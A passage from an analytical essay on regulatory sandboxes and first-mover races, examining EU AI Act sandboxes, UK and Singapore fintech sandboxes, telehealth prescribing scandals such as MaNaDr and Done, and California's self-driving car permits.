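If several jurisdictions compete in this way, a firm can practice sandbox arbitrage, which means choosing the jurisdiction with the least demanding program. Ahern explains how this could happen in the EU. The AI Act leaves each country a lot of freedom in designing its sandbox, so countries may interpret the same duties differently. A firm could pick a lenient sandbox and take its exit report to the body that assesses whether the firm's product complies with the act. That body must take the report into account favorably,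 and a product that passes can be sold throughout the EU.

The gain would be limited, though. An EU sandbox can't excuse a firm from the act's requirements, and its exit report doesn't create a presumption that the product complies, so the independent assessor can still refuse to approve it. American waivers make lenient states more attractive, but a firm that chose the most lenient state would still need permission from the next one, where officials could ask for more evidence.

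Ahern warns about what could happen. She reviewed EU countries' preparations as of June 2025, when most had no working sandbox for a firm to choose. The Foundation for American Innovation also warns of arbitrage and a race to the bottom, but in special economic zones, where a government suspends many rules at once, and it gives no example. Neither source shows that an AI firm has chosen a sandbox because it required less evidence.

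Outside sandboxes, there is evidence that firms consider requirements when deciding where to start. Uber moved self-driving test cars to Arizona after a dispute over permits in California. Stent makers, many of them American, usually launched first in the EU, which required less testing, and Grennan and Town found that 81 percent of the stents sold there never reached the US. But the EU is also a huge market that the makers would have wanted to enter anyway, so the pattern doesn't prove that they were avoiding American tests.

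Drug companies moved in the other direction. According to figures Olson cites, the number of new drugs launched first in the US rose from 44 in 1982–1992 to 156 in 1993–2003, while first launches in the EU fell from 260 to 151. The FDA began working to deadlines at the start of the second period, and faster reviews may have attracted some of these launches, although companies had other reasons to choose the US. The agency still generally asked for two large controlled trials. Drugs launched first in the US then had fewer serious reactions, so companies don't seem to have gone there to sell less safe drugs.

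## Fintech sandboxes

Finance has had regulatory sandboxes longer than any other field, so a race for first approvals has had time to appear there. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first sandbox in 2016 for fintech firms, which use new technology to offer services such as payments, insurance and investment advice. Some of these firms wanted to automate work that qualified financial advisers do, which makes their products fairly similar to today's AI services.

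### How the UK sandbox worked

At first the FCA admitted firms to its sandbox in cohorts, with two six-month test periods a year. *FCA announces successful regulatory sandbox participants and second cohort application window* (Lovegrove and Weatherill, 2016) gives the timetable for the second cohort. Firms could apply from 21 November 2016 to 19 January 2017, then had about ten weeks to design their tests, and the FCA wanted the tests ready to start in May. Applying on the first day presumably gave a firm little advantage, but missing the window delayed it by months.

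The FCA's *Sandbox eligibility criteria* required a firm to be in scope, offer a genuine innovation, benefit consumers, need the sandbox and be ready to test. On readiness, the FCA looked for clear objectives, enough money to pay redress, and "some testing" already done, though it didn't say how much.

The FCA gave each successful applicant a case officer. Most startups also received a restricted authorization, which let them serve only as many customers as their test plan allowed. The FCA could also waive rules, give individual guidance or promise in writing not to take enforcement action. *Business and Regulatory Responses to Artificial Intelligence* (Fenwick, Vermeulen and Corrales Compagnucci, 2018) gives the default length of a test as three to six months. Each test needed enough customers to produce statistically useful data, and the firm had to tell them about the test and any compensation.

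Other safeguards depended on the product. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) describes a firm that promised to sell a customer's house within 90 days or lend 95 percent of its value interest-free. The FCA made it hold extra capital in case many houses failed to sell. Firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies often had to guarantee a full refund if the money went missing. Another firm sent customers automated financial advice but told them not to act on it until a qualified adviser had checked it and a second message confirmed that it was suitable. Every firm also needed an exit plan so that it could stop the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible.

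The FCA accepted 24 of the 69 applications to the first cohort, according to FinTech Weekly's *Is it still playtime in the sandbox?* Over the first two cohorts, the FCA accepted 50 of 146 applicants, and 41 had tested or were testing by October 2017. Three quarters of the first cohort completed their tests, and around 90 percent of those were heading for a wider launch. About a third of the firms that tested changed their business model significantly before launch. Deloitte later counted 89 acceptances from 276 applications, a similar acceptance rate.

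The nine accepted firms that never tested had reasons such as failing to sign up a partner they needed. Banks refused to open accounts for several participants, and connecting to other firms' data systems sometimes took longer than planned. Much of the time that a fintech firm in a hurry could save was therefore in steps unrelated to safety evidence. That weakens the third premise, that hurry reduces the evidence, at least for services that depend so much on other companies.

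### Whether the novelty test rewarded the first applicant

A requirement of "genuine innovation" could create a race by itself, because a service becomes less new each time another firm offers it. Under its original criteria, the FCA counted it in a firm's favor if desk research found "few or no comparable offerings already established on the market", and counted numerous similar offerings against the firm. The test mattered because the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* requires applicants to meet all the criteria.

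The wording is less strict than it first appears. Suppose a firm enters the sandbox with an automated debt adviser, and a rival applies with a similar one six months later. The first firm's service is still in a small trial, so it is hardly established on the market. Even after a full launch, one comparable service still counts as "few". The criterion would start to exclude applicants at perhaps the fourth or fifth firm, so a lead of a few months over the nearest rival would give a firm very little advantage.

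The FCA's early choices fit this reading. Of the firms in the first two cohorts, 17 used distributed ledgers, the shared record-keeping technology behind digital currencies. Several of them tested the same basic idea of converting pounds into a digital currency and then into another country's currency. The FCA also admitted a number of automated advisers and savings apps. Similar firms could clearly get in together. The 2017 report doesn't break down the 96 unsuccessful applications by reason, so it is harder to tell whether the FCA turned others away for being too similar. The current *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* are looser still and accept "a new version of an existing model".

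Singapore had a stricter rule. The Monetary Authority of Singapore's (MAS) *FinTech Regulatory Sandbox Guidelines* (2016) warned that the sandbox might not suit a service similar to one already offered in Singapore, unless the applicant used a different technology or used the same technology differently. MAS's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Enhances FinTech Regulatory Sandbox With Sandbox Plus* (2021) described the rule more bluntly, stating that a company was eligible "only if no similar implementations were observed in Singapore". Under that rule, a firm could be kept out of the sandbox because another had already introduced a similar service.

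In January 2022, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) launched Sandbox Plus, which opened the sandbox to early adopters as well as first movers. MAS said this would give consumers more choice. It also let first movers apply for a grant of up to S$500,000, covering half their costs. The program doesn't seem to have helped followers much. In a reply from October 2025, MAS reported that it had approved no applicants for Sandbox Plus, because most applications relied on technologies and solutions that already existed in Singapore. At least one regulator has therefore turned firms away from a sandbox for arriving after others.

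But those firms didn't necessarily lose the market. Singapore rejected some applicants to its main sandbox because existing rules already allowed their business. A fintech firm that isn't novel enough can often get an ordinary license, and 15 of the 19 firms that Singapore accepted eventually got one. An AI service that does a doctor's or lawyer's work may have no ordinary license available. If a state applied Singapore's old rule to AI prescribing, the second company could be shut out until the legislature changed the law, so companies would have a strong incentive to finish even a week before a rival.

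Singapore's procedure also gave firms little to lose by filing early. An applicant could revise and resubmit after discussing its application with the regulator, which published the names of approved firms but not of applicants. A firm that feared a hidden rival could therefore file with thin evidence and improve it later. In its guidelines, however, the regulator asked firms to do laboratory testing before applying and to provide evidence from preliminary tests and an estimate of the largest possible loss. The record contains no evidence that a firm filed before it was ready in order to beat another.

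The guidelines acknowledge the pioneer's problem in a worked example. An imaginary firm has tested its service thoroughly but can't tell whether it has dealt with the main risks, because "there was no precedent to guide the testing". Under ordinary licensing, the regulator might take longer to understand such a firm, and the firm might launch in another country instead. Stern measured the same delay in medical devices. The sandbox was partly an attempt to remove this delay, which would reduce the disadvantage of going first.

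### What approval was worth to investors

Startups often say that a regulator's approval helps them raise money. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) tested this with investment records from 2014 to mid-2019. The FCA had accepted 118 firms in five cohorts by then. Excluding large companies and firms with missing data left 56.

The study first compared firms already in the sandbox with firms that would enter in a later cohort, which helps because the FCA considered all of them good enough to admit. It then matched 54 of the sandbox firms to 158 outsiders of similar age, industry and location, with a chief executive of the same sex. Both comparisons gave nearly the same results. Firms raised about 15 percent more capital after entering, or roughly $700,000 on an average deal. Their chance of raising money in any given quarter rose by about 3 percentage points,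 from a base of about 6 percent.

The effect on the chance of raising money is easier to interpret than the effect on the amount raised. If firms raise money 50 percent more often and their deals stay the same size, they should raise about 50 percent more capital, not 15 percent. The figures don't match because firms raised nothing in most quarters, so Cornelli and colleagues analyzed the logarithm of one plus the amount raised. With that many zeros, the result doesn't translate neatly into a percentage. Methods designed for data with many zeros also showed a gain, so the direction of the effect looks more reliable than its size.

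The gain was largest for young and small firms, and much of the new money came from investors who hadn't backed the firm before, especially Americans. The gain peaked in the third quarter after entry and had faded after about two years. Cornelli and colleagues think investors took admission as a sign of quality. They also think the case officer's advice helped, since firms whose chief executives had a background in law or finance gained less. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), also reports that entrants were more likely to survive and filed more patents.

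Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, studied the same five cohorts and found no such gain. They matched each sandbox startup to a fast-growing startup of the same age in the same industry. Sandbox firms raised money in 17.4 percent of quarters and the matched firms in 12.8 percent, but the sandbox firms were already doing better before they entered. They raised money in 19.6 percent of quarters before entry and 16.2 percent afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that the FCA chose firms that were already stronger and that the sandbox did little to improve them.

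The two teams used different controls and samples, and Hellmann and colleagues had only 38 sandbox firms in their funding data. Hellmann's team also followed firms for up to three years after entry, so a boost that lasted a few quarters could be hard to detect in the average. The best reading of both papers together is probably that the gain is short-lived, though it may still decide whether a startup with six months of cash left survives.

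Both teams measured what a firm gains from entering the sandbox, but neither compared the first firm of a kind with the second. The gain they measured is not specific to first movers, since the sandbox also admitted a second automated adviser. Finding a first-mover advantage would require grouping the firms by product and checking whether the earliest in each group drew more attention from investors.

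However, Hellmann and colleagues also found that after a firm entered the sandbox, more startups appeared in its industry two or three quarters later, and more of the industry's other startups raised money a year later. They suggest that rivals copy what the regulator has accepted. For example, the first regulated crowdfunding platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could expect the same treatment. The link may not be causal, because a fashionable industry might attract sandbox applicants and other startups at the same time. But if it is, competitors benefited from the first firm's work with the regulator, and the first premise, that firms gain from being first, looks weaker in fintech than in drugs.

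### What the tests revealed about safety

According to the FCA, all the tests in the first year kept to the standard safeguards, and only one firm used its exit plan, which it did because too few customers signed up. The FCA's report has no figures on how many customers took part, complained or lost money. Without those, nobody can calculate a safety margin for any of the 41 firms, or compare the first automated adviser with the next. Cornelli and colleagues didn't evaluate effects on consumers either, because they thought it was too early. Their later results on survival are only about the firms.

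Firms often ran these tests to learn whether people would buy the product and at what price, not to measure harm. A test can settle those questions while revealing little about rare losses. Even if none of 300 customers had a loss, a harm rate of 1 percent would still be plausible, and bad pension advice might not show up as a loss for twenty years.

The UK record gives mixed support to the fourth premise, that regulators let thin evidence through. The FCA admitted firms on little evidence, but it limited the number of customers and often had a professional check the output, so few people could be hurt. The risk was greater once the limits ended. Most firms with a restricted authorization went on to get a full one. They had to meet the normal conditions, such as competence and financial viability, but a competent, solvent firm may still not know how often its software gives bad advice.

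Singapore relaxed more, listing capital requirements, management experience and track record among the rules it might suspend, but it kept its rules on honesty, money laundering and the handling of customers' money. Requiring extra capital, as the FCA did with the house-selling firm, seems the better model for a pioneer whose failure rate nobody knows.

Critics think sandboxes do harm even when the tests go well. Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, has argued that they give up consumer protection in the hope of innovation. Eric Brown and Dóra Piroska accuse the FCA's sandbox of "riskwashing", meaning that a regulator's involvement makes a risky product look safer than it is. The Regulatory Review reports a similar complaint, that sandboxes create a façade of legitimacy without dealing with risks to the wider system. Some critics of sandboxes don't want more regulation. Hester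 Peirce, a commissioner at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, worried in 2018 that a regulator who runs a sandbox becomes a gatekeeper and slows innovation.

In 2017, before the riskwashing charge, the FCA argued that small tests let it see problems before a product reaches the mass market, and that firms build in protections they would otherwise have left out. One participant said that constant contact with the regulator had led it to write more rigorous policies. This is a reasonable defense of the test period, but it doesn't address the worry about what people infer from a firm's admission to the sandbox.

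The funding studies give some support to the worry about riskwashing. If investors treat admission to the sandbox as a mark of quality, customers may do the same. Hellmann and colleagues quote Deloitte's interviews with participants, which found that admission raised firms' credibility with both groups. Yet the FCA chose firms for novelty, likely benefit and readiness, not for a proven safety record. An investor can hire someone to investigate a firm, but a customer with unmanageable debts probably can't. Riskwashing is therefore a plausible danger, but showing that it happened would take evidence that customers trusted these firms too much and lost money as a result. The funding studies didn't look for that evidence.

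### Why few firms came to the American sandboxes

Arizona opened the first state fintech sandbox in the US in 2018, and other states soon followed. By 2024 at least eleven states had opened sandboxes for fintech and other fields, according to *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandboxes* (Nabil, 2024). Legislatures could easily pass these laws by copying another state's text, but many of the programs struggled to attract participants. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau created its own sandbox for compliance questions in 2019 and let it lapse in 2022. Nabil, who favors sandboxes, concludes that a few well-designed national sandboxes might be better than many struggling state ones.

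The small number of applicants is the clearest evidence in fintech against the second premise, that the reward makes firms hurry. Each new state program offered another set of first approvals. If these had been worth much, firms would have lined up for them, as generic drug makers did outside the FDA's building. States seem to have competed harder for firms than firms did for places. With so few rivals, a first mover had little reason to fear being overtaken while it finished testing.

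A state's waiver had little value partly because its scope was narrow. A payments company wants customers across the country, and several American agencies share responsibility for finance, but Arizona could excuse the company only from Arizona's rules. The FCA could offer a test in a national market under a single regulator, and it received 146 applications in its first two rounds. State waivers for AI companies have the same limit.

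AI companies may want a waiver more than fintech firms did. Many fintech firms could already sell their product legally, for example with an ordinary license or through a licensed partner. A waiver that lifts an outright ban is more valuable, as Utah's legal services sandbox suggests. The state's supreme court set it up in 2020 to let businesses owned by non-lawyers, and some that weren't law firms at all, provide certain legal services that the usual rules forbid. It admitted more than 30, which Nabil calls uncharacteristic of American fintech sandboxes. One program is weak evidence, and its design or staff may explain the turnout equally well. The court also admitted these businesses alongside one another, so none had much reason to rush to be first.

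## Telehealth under sandboxes and emergency waivers

Telehealth, meaning care by video, phone or text message, is closer to AI medicine than fintech is, because a careless decision can injure someone. Singapore invited a few providers into a supervised sandbox in 2018, whereas the United States lifted a restriction on remote prescribing for every eligible clinician at once in 2020, to keep care going during the Covid-19 pandemic. Human clinicians made the medical decisions in both countries, but some came to spend a minute or less on each patient.

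### Singapore's sandbox

Singapore's Ministry of Health opened its telemedicine sandbox on 18 April 2018, as the first part of the Licensing Experimentation and Adaptation Programme. The law on clinics didn't yet cover telemedicine, and the ministry wanted to understand the risks before it wrote licensing rules. According to the ministry's *MOH Launches First Regulatory Sandbox to Support Development of Telemedicine* (2018), participants had to accept limits on their services, protect patient data and take steps to reduce risks. In return, they would get an early view of the coming rules.

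The ministry approached selected providers itself. The Singapore Medical Council's circular to doctors, *Telemedicine and Issuance of Online Medical Certificates* (2018), explains that the ministry would ask for key data on a service, depending on how the service worked. Participating providers displayed a logo that linked to a ministry page where patients could complain. Neither document sets a number of test cases or an acceptable error rate, so providers couldn't tell from them how much safety evidence was enough.

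Providers gained little by entering the sandbox first. WhiteCoat and RingMD were the first two participants, and RingMD advertised its place in the sandbox alongside video consultations for S$20. Four more providers joined less than five months later, according to a newsletter from the law firm Baker McKenzie, *More Medical Service Providers Join the Ministry of Health's Telemedicine Sandbox* (2018). Doctors outside the sandbox could also keep treating patients remotely, as long as they followed the profession's ethical code, which requires them to try to provide the same quality of care as in person.

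The ministry closed the sandbox in February 2021. In *Voluntary Listing of Direct Telemedicine Service Providers* (2021), it said that 11 providers had given over 40,000 consultations, with no major safety issues or complaints reported. If someone had checked every consultation and found no serious harm, the highest plausible rate of serious harm would be about one in 13,000, by the rule of three. But the ministry relied on reports, and a patient whose doctor missed an early cancer on a video call might not find out for years.

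The sandbox did produce some practical safeguards. Doctors learned to confirm the patient's identity over live video and to ask for the patient's location at the start, in case they needed to send an ambulance. The ministry put these lessons into a free online course.

The ministry then reduced supervision considerably, replacing the sandbox with a voluntary list of providers whose doctors had taken the course and who declared that they met the ministry's safety measures. Nearly 500 providers were on the list by 22 February 2021. The ministry had expected to start licensing in 2020, but licensing began only on 26 June 2023, according to its *Licensing Telemedicine Service under HCSA*. For more than two years, the list was the main check specific to telemedicine, and it relied heavily on providers' own declarations.

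### MaNaDr's one-minute consultations

One provider, MaNaDr, grew in those years to nearly 100,000 teleconsultations a month by the end of May 2023, a few weeks before licensing began. Its parent company, Mobile-health Network Solutions, reported the figure in its *Form F-1 Registration Statement* (2024), filed to sell shares in the US. The filing promotes MaNaDr's low prices and cites market research that ranked it first in Singapore for daily teleconsultations.

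In August 2024, after several complaints, the ministry ordered MaNaDr Clinic to stop seeing patients remotely. *MaNaDr Clinic Instructed to Stop Provision of Outpatient Medical Services via Teleconsultation* (2024) describes very short consultations and patients who received several medical certificates for sick leave within a short period. By October, the ministry had also found case notes that were far too detailed for the length of the call, and others that were almost empty. It referred 41 doctors to the medical council, according to *Regulatory Action Against MaNaDr Clinic and Doctors Involved In Potential Professional Misconduct* (2024). Thirteen of them had jobs in public healthcare, and most of those 13 had taken MaNaDr calls while on duty there.

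The ministry revoked MaNaDr Clinic's license on 20 December 2024. In one sampled month, more than 100,000 consultations had involved video calls of a minute or less, and the shortest lasted one second, according to *Revocation of MaNaDr Clinic Pte Ltd's Licence to Provide Outpatient Medical Services* (2024). The ministry blamed "an entrenched culture of disregard" for ethical and clinical standards. The case proves bad care, but the ministry didn't publish a count of injured patients, so we can't tell from it how much harm resulted.

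MaNaDr had very probably been in the sandbox, although the ministry's published documents don't confirm it. A Baker McKenzie newsletter, reprinted by Conventus Law (2018), lists MaNaDr as one of the four providers that joined on 7 September 2018 and says it offered both telemedicine and house calls. The newsletter gives an exact date and appeared a month after it, so a mistake seems unlikely. The ministry's launch notice names only WhiteCoat and RingMD, and its closing statement gives a total of 11 providers without naming them. Its current page, *Regulatory sandbox*, doesn't list participants, and the revocation notice doesn't mention the sandbox.

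If the newsletter is right, taking part in a sandbox didn't ensure that a provider was safe six years later. The sandbox was also too small to test what happens when a provider grows this fast. In a single month, MaNaDr had more than twice as many calls lasting a minute or less as all 11 sandbox providers together had consultations in almost three years.

### The American waiver

The rule that the US lifted comes from the Ryan Haight Act of 2008, which generally requires a clinician to examine a patient in person at least once before prescribing a controlled drug over the internet. Controlled drugs include opioids and stimulants such as Adderall, a treatment for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Congress named the act after an 18-year-old who died from an overdose of the painkiller Vicodin. He got the drug from an online pharmacy, on a prescription from a doctor who had never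 examined him.

In March 2020, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) allowed clinicians to prescribe controlled substances without first seeing the patient in person. Telehealth companies didn't have to apply, so none could win approval before the others, and none had to meet an evidence requirement. Other prescribing rules remained, including the rule that every prescription needs a legitimate medical purpose.

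Cerebral, one of the companies that grew under the waiver, sold online mental health treatment by subscription to hundreds of thousands of patients, according to *Telehealth company to pay $3.6M for encouraging distribution of controlled substances* in Becker's Behavioral Health. It expanded into controlled drugs between 2019 and 2022, and from February 2021 to October 2022 it took internal measures to increase prescribing. Healthcare Dive reports that Cerebral raised hundreds of millions of dollars during the pandemic. Regulators said it had tried to increase stimulant prescriptions to keep patients longer and earn more revenue.

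Cerebral avoided prosecution by settling with federal prosecutors in an agreement dated 1 November 2024. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Telehealth Company Cerebral Agrees to Pay Over $3.6 Million* describes business practices that "encouraged the unauthorized distribution of controlled substances". The company agreed to forfeit $3.65 million. It also owed a fine of $2.92 million, but prosecutors accepted that it couldn't pay, according to TechTarget's *Pushing ADHD telehealth prescriptions costs Cerebral millions*. Rogers's finding that liability made device makers more careful is less reassuring if even a startup that raised as much money as Cerebral can't pay a modest fine.

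A separate federal case concerned Cerebral's treatment of customers rather than its prescribing. In April 2024, the company agreed to pay about $7 million, including $5.1 million in partial refunds, over claims that it had misused health data for advertising and misled people about how to cancel. The Markup's *Cerebral to Pay $7 Million Fine* (2024) notes that Cerebral's former chief executive, Kyle Robertson, had not agreed to settle.

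The case against Done, which sold ADHD treatment by subscription, was far more serious. In 2024, the Justice Department announced the arrests of Done's founder and chief executive, Ruthia He, and its clinical president, David Brody. The department called these its first criminal drug distribution prosecutions related to a digital health company that used telemedicine. Prosecutors alleged that the defendants had "exploited the COVID-19 pandemic", as quoted by the law blog barnoldlaw (2024). A jury convicted both of illegally distributing Adderall and conspiring to commit health care fraud, according to HHS OIG's *Founder/CEO and Clinical President of Digital Health Company Convicted* (2025). It also convicted He of conspiring to obstruct justice. In July 2026, a court sentenced He to six years in prison and Brody to two, and fined each $1 million.

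The IRS's *Founder/CEO and clinical president of digital health company sentenced* (2026) describes how Done came to distribute more than 37 million pills. Done spent over $40 million on social media advertising and hoped to reach a valuation above $1 billion. It limited first visits to half the usual length and pressed clinicians to prescribe stimulants even when they didn't believe the patient had ADHD. Clinicians who refused to take part lost their jobs or weren't hired. Some who signed a prescription every 30 seconds earned up to $60,000 a month.

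Refills were even easier to get. After the first diagnosis, Done's software generated a message that the patient wanted more, and a clinician signed. Some patients went years without seeing a clinician, and clinicians kept authorizing refills for some who had died. Brody himself prescribed 394,324 pills to 6,559 people without evaluating them or opening their records. A clinician's signature is therefore weak evidence that anyone reviewed the case, which also matters for AI prescription pilots that rely on doctors to check renewals.

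### Telehealth beyond the scandals

Prosecutors pursued Cerebral and Done because of how the two companies operated, so the cases can't show how often remote prescribing went wrong elsewhere. A fair test would compare overdoses and other harms among similar patients who were prescribed the same drugs either remotely or in person.

The US government evidently thinks remote prescribing is worth keeping. The DEA (2026) presents its permanent rule as a way to continue care for people who depend on telehealth, including rural and elderly patients and those who have trouble getting around. People with opioid addiction will still be able to get medicines such as buprenorphine after a phone call without video. These are reasons for the policy, but they don't show how much harm remote prescribing causes.

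Stimulants are more contested. *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule* (Kuntz, 2026) reports that public comments on the DEA's proposal raised concerns about overprescribing. A count of prescriptions couldn't show whether stimulants were overprescribed, because it would include both people who needed treatment and people who had merely seen an advertisement.

By January 2025, Singapore's health ministry had investigated or was investigating eight telemedicine providers. It had finished three cases, which ended in the revocation of MaNaDr's licence, a short suspension and a stern warning, according to its *Inappropriate Telemedicine Practices* (2025). Eight is few compared with the nearly 500 providers on the 2021 list, although the ministry may not have found every offender. Counting providers also understates the problem because one of the eight is among the country's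 largest.

### Racing for approval or for customers

Firms racing for approval compete to file or finish first, and may cut the testing they do beforehand. That race ends when the regulator makes a decision. Once the rule is lifted for everyone, firms compete for customers, and care is the easiest thing to cut. A firm can therefore bring excellent evidence to the regulator and still run a dangerous service two years later, because it no longer offers the service it tested.

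Doctors' time is the main cost a telehealth company can cut. At ten minutes each, 100,000 consultations take about 16,700 hours, or a month's full-time work for roughly 100 doctors. At one minute each, about ten doctors could handle them in the same month. The faster company can charge less than a careful rival, and patients who only want a sick note may prefer it.

The three companies fit this second kind of competition much better than the first. Cerebral and Done had no approval to compete for. If the newsletter is right, MaNaDr entered Singapore's sandbox months after WhiteCoat and RingMD, yet it later handled more consultations a day than any other provider. That counts against the first premise, that being first gives a company an advantage, at least when the lead is only a few months and customers can switch by downloading another app.

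It is less certain that competition caused the bad care. The official accounts of Done describe a company chasing growth and a high valuation, but don't show that it feared a particular competitor. A monopoly might also push clinicians to sign faster, since each extra subscriber would still bring in money. These cases show that the reward for growth was strong enough to override medical judgment. It is a reasonable guess that competition made that reward stronger.

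Safety failed mainly during growth, but the American waiver also removed a safeguard at entry, the required in-person visit. The visit gives a clinician the chance to notice that a patient is unwell or lying. It also limits how quickly an online company can expand, because every new patient needs an examination room. The DEA removed that limit without requiring anything from companies in its place.

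An application form would probably not have been an adequate replacement. The company Done falsely assured insurers that it followed the standard criteria for diagnosing ADHD and used urine drug tests, and it could have told a regulator the same. A regulator would have been more likely to catch Done by checking how many prescriptions each clinician signed per hour once it was operating.

A provider can meet a simple threshold without giving adequate care. After the clinic lost its license, MaNaDr's management announced that consultations on its platform had to last at least one minute before a doctor could issue a medical certificate. The ministry replied in *Clarifications on Claims Made by MaNaDr* (2025) that lasting a minute didn't make a consultation adequate, because adequacy depends on the quality of care.

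### The permanent American rule

The DEA extended the American waiver four times while it worked on a permanent replacement, which it published on 2 December 2026 in *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026). The new rule takes effect on 1 January 2027, but clinicians keep their temporary authority until 15 August 2027. Those who apply for a special registration by that date may keep using it while they wait for a decision.

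One type of registration will cover the less tightly controlled drugs, including buprenorphine. The other will also cover the group that includes Adderall, but will be open only to clinicians in seven specialties, such as psychiatry and hospice care. Clinicians will also have to check state databases of controlled-drug prescriptions, which can reveal patients collecting pills from several prescribers.

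The DEA dropped two proposals that addressed growth more directly. One would have capped remote prescriptions at half of a clinician's prescriptions for the most tightly controlled group of drugs, according to Kuntz. The other would have required telehealth platforms to register. Pharmacies will start reporting data on these prescriptions in 2028, and clinicians in 2032.

Singapore also exempts companies that supply only software, but an organization that hires doctors for remote consultations needs a license and is responsible for their work. The health ministry could therefore shut down MaNaDr Clinic without proving a crime. The DEA will register the clinicians who sign prescriptions but not a company like Done, whose managers decided how fast the clinicians had to sign them.

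## Self-driving car permits

California has issued permits for self-driving cars in stages since 2014, making its program one of the longest trials of staged authorization for AI. Companies have to report crashes, which makes them easier to count than missed diagnoses. Uber left the state rather than apply for a permit. Cruise won the first permit to charge for driverless rides and lost it 16 months later. Waymo was still expanding in August 2026.

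### California's permits

A robotaxi company in California needs permits from both the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The DMV's first rules, from September 2014, required a person behind the wheel. Rules for driverless testing and public use took effect on 2 April 2018, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018). By then, 50 manufacturers had permits to test with a driver.

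The 2018 regulations, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, relied heavily on companies' own assurances. Before testing on public roads, a company had to test its cars under controlled conditions and decide for itself that they were safe. It also needed a training program for test drivers and $5 million in insurance or other funds to pay for injuries. To remove the driver, it had to certify that the car could drive itself, set up a link to a remote operator and tell police how to deal with the car. For deployment, the stage that allows commercial service, it had to report its test miles, describe its methods and explain any crash that caused injury or more than $1,000 in damage.

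These rules set no minimum mileage or maximum crash rate. The DMV could refuse a permit if it found the testing inadequate, but a company couldn't tell in advance how much testing would be enough. A company in a hurry therefore had a reason to apply after as little testing as it thought the DMV might accept.

In 2018 the CPUC created two pilot programs for free rides, one with a safety driver in the car and one without. In 2020 it added deployment programs that let companies charge. To charge for driverless rides, a company needs the DMV's deployment permit, insurance and a passenger safety plan, as the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains. The plan covers, for example, how riders find the right car, reach a support agent or deal with a hostile person outside. The commissioners vote on a company's first application, and staff handle later changes.

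The CPUC has little authority over how well a car drives. In 2026, San Diego's transit agency objected to Waymo's expansion because stalled cars could block buses and trolleys, citing a December 2025 power outage in San Francisco. CPUC staff replied that the DMV was responsible for safe driving and that they could only check whether Waymo's plan met the rules. Pedestrians therefore depend mainly on the DMV for protection.

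### What changed in 2026

On 28 April 2026 the DMV adopted much stricter rules and is phasing them in. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the main changes, and the table compares them with the 2018 rules for ordinary cars.

| Step | Evidence under the 2018 rules | Evidence under the 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
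| Testing with a safety driver | Controlled tests that simulate the intended roads; driver training | Also a description of the safety case |
| Testing without a driver | Certification that the car can drive itself; remote link; plan for police and firefighters | Also 50,000 miles with a safety driver; data on crashes, system failures and hard braking; safety case |
| Deployment without a driver | Summary of miles, methods and crashes; certification that the cars are safe | Also 50,000 miles without a driver; data on stalled cars; safety case |

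A company must normally drive another 25,000 miles before it enters a new area, adds a vehicle model or raises its top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* require companies to drive these miles throughout the area and range of conditions in which they intend to operate. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), the CPUC's requirements haven't changed.

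The required mileage alone shows little about safety. By the rule of three, a car that completes 50,000 miles without injuring anyone could still injure someone every 17,000 miles or so. The two steps together come to 100,000 miles, about 1/2,700 of the distance needed to show that driverless cars kill no more people than human drivers do. Such a low minimum mainly stops newcomers who have barely tested. It wouldn't have delayed the best-known companies. Cruise drove about 770,000 test miles in California in 2020 alone, and Uber had driven about 2 million miles by the end of 2017, a few months before its fatal crash.

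A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car doesn't pose an unreasonable risk. The California DMV may ask outside experts to help review it, but the company submits a description of the safety case, not all the evidence, which can be "highly technical and voluminous", according to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. The rules give no figure for an unreasonable risk, so nobody can calculate a safety margin from them.

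The DMV also dropped its best-known safety statistic, the number of times the software disengaged or a test driver took over. It concluded that this number gave no meaningful insight into safety because it included precautionary takeovers as well as real failures. A company could also lower its number by telling drivers to intervene less, which would make testing more dangerous. Companies now report system failures instead.

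California is the only state that requires a set number of test miles, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A company that wants to launch sooner can start elsewhere, as Uber did.

### Uber and the Tempe crash

In December 2016, Uber began giving rides in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a testing permit. It argued that it didn't need one because a person in the driver's seat watched the road at all times. The DMV disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars a week later. Uber then sent its cars to Arizona, where the governor publicly welcomed them.

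Uber didn't avoid much safety testing by leaving California, although the move looks like sandbox arbitrage. A California testing permit cost $150, and 20 companies already had one. Uber got one in March 2017. The larger burden was probably publicity, since permit holders had to report crashes and the times a human driver took over from the software.

Uber's leaders believed they were in a race. In 2016 its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, told Business Insider that if a rival launched a cheaper self-driving service first, "Uber is no longer a thing."

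On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal crash investigator, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but Uber hadn't designed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk, as Smart Cities Dive reported. It kept reclassifying her as "vehicle", "pedestrian" or "other", so it failed to predict her path. It recognized an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also programmed a one-second pause before hard braking, to avoid stopping for false alarms.

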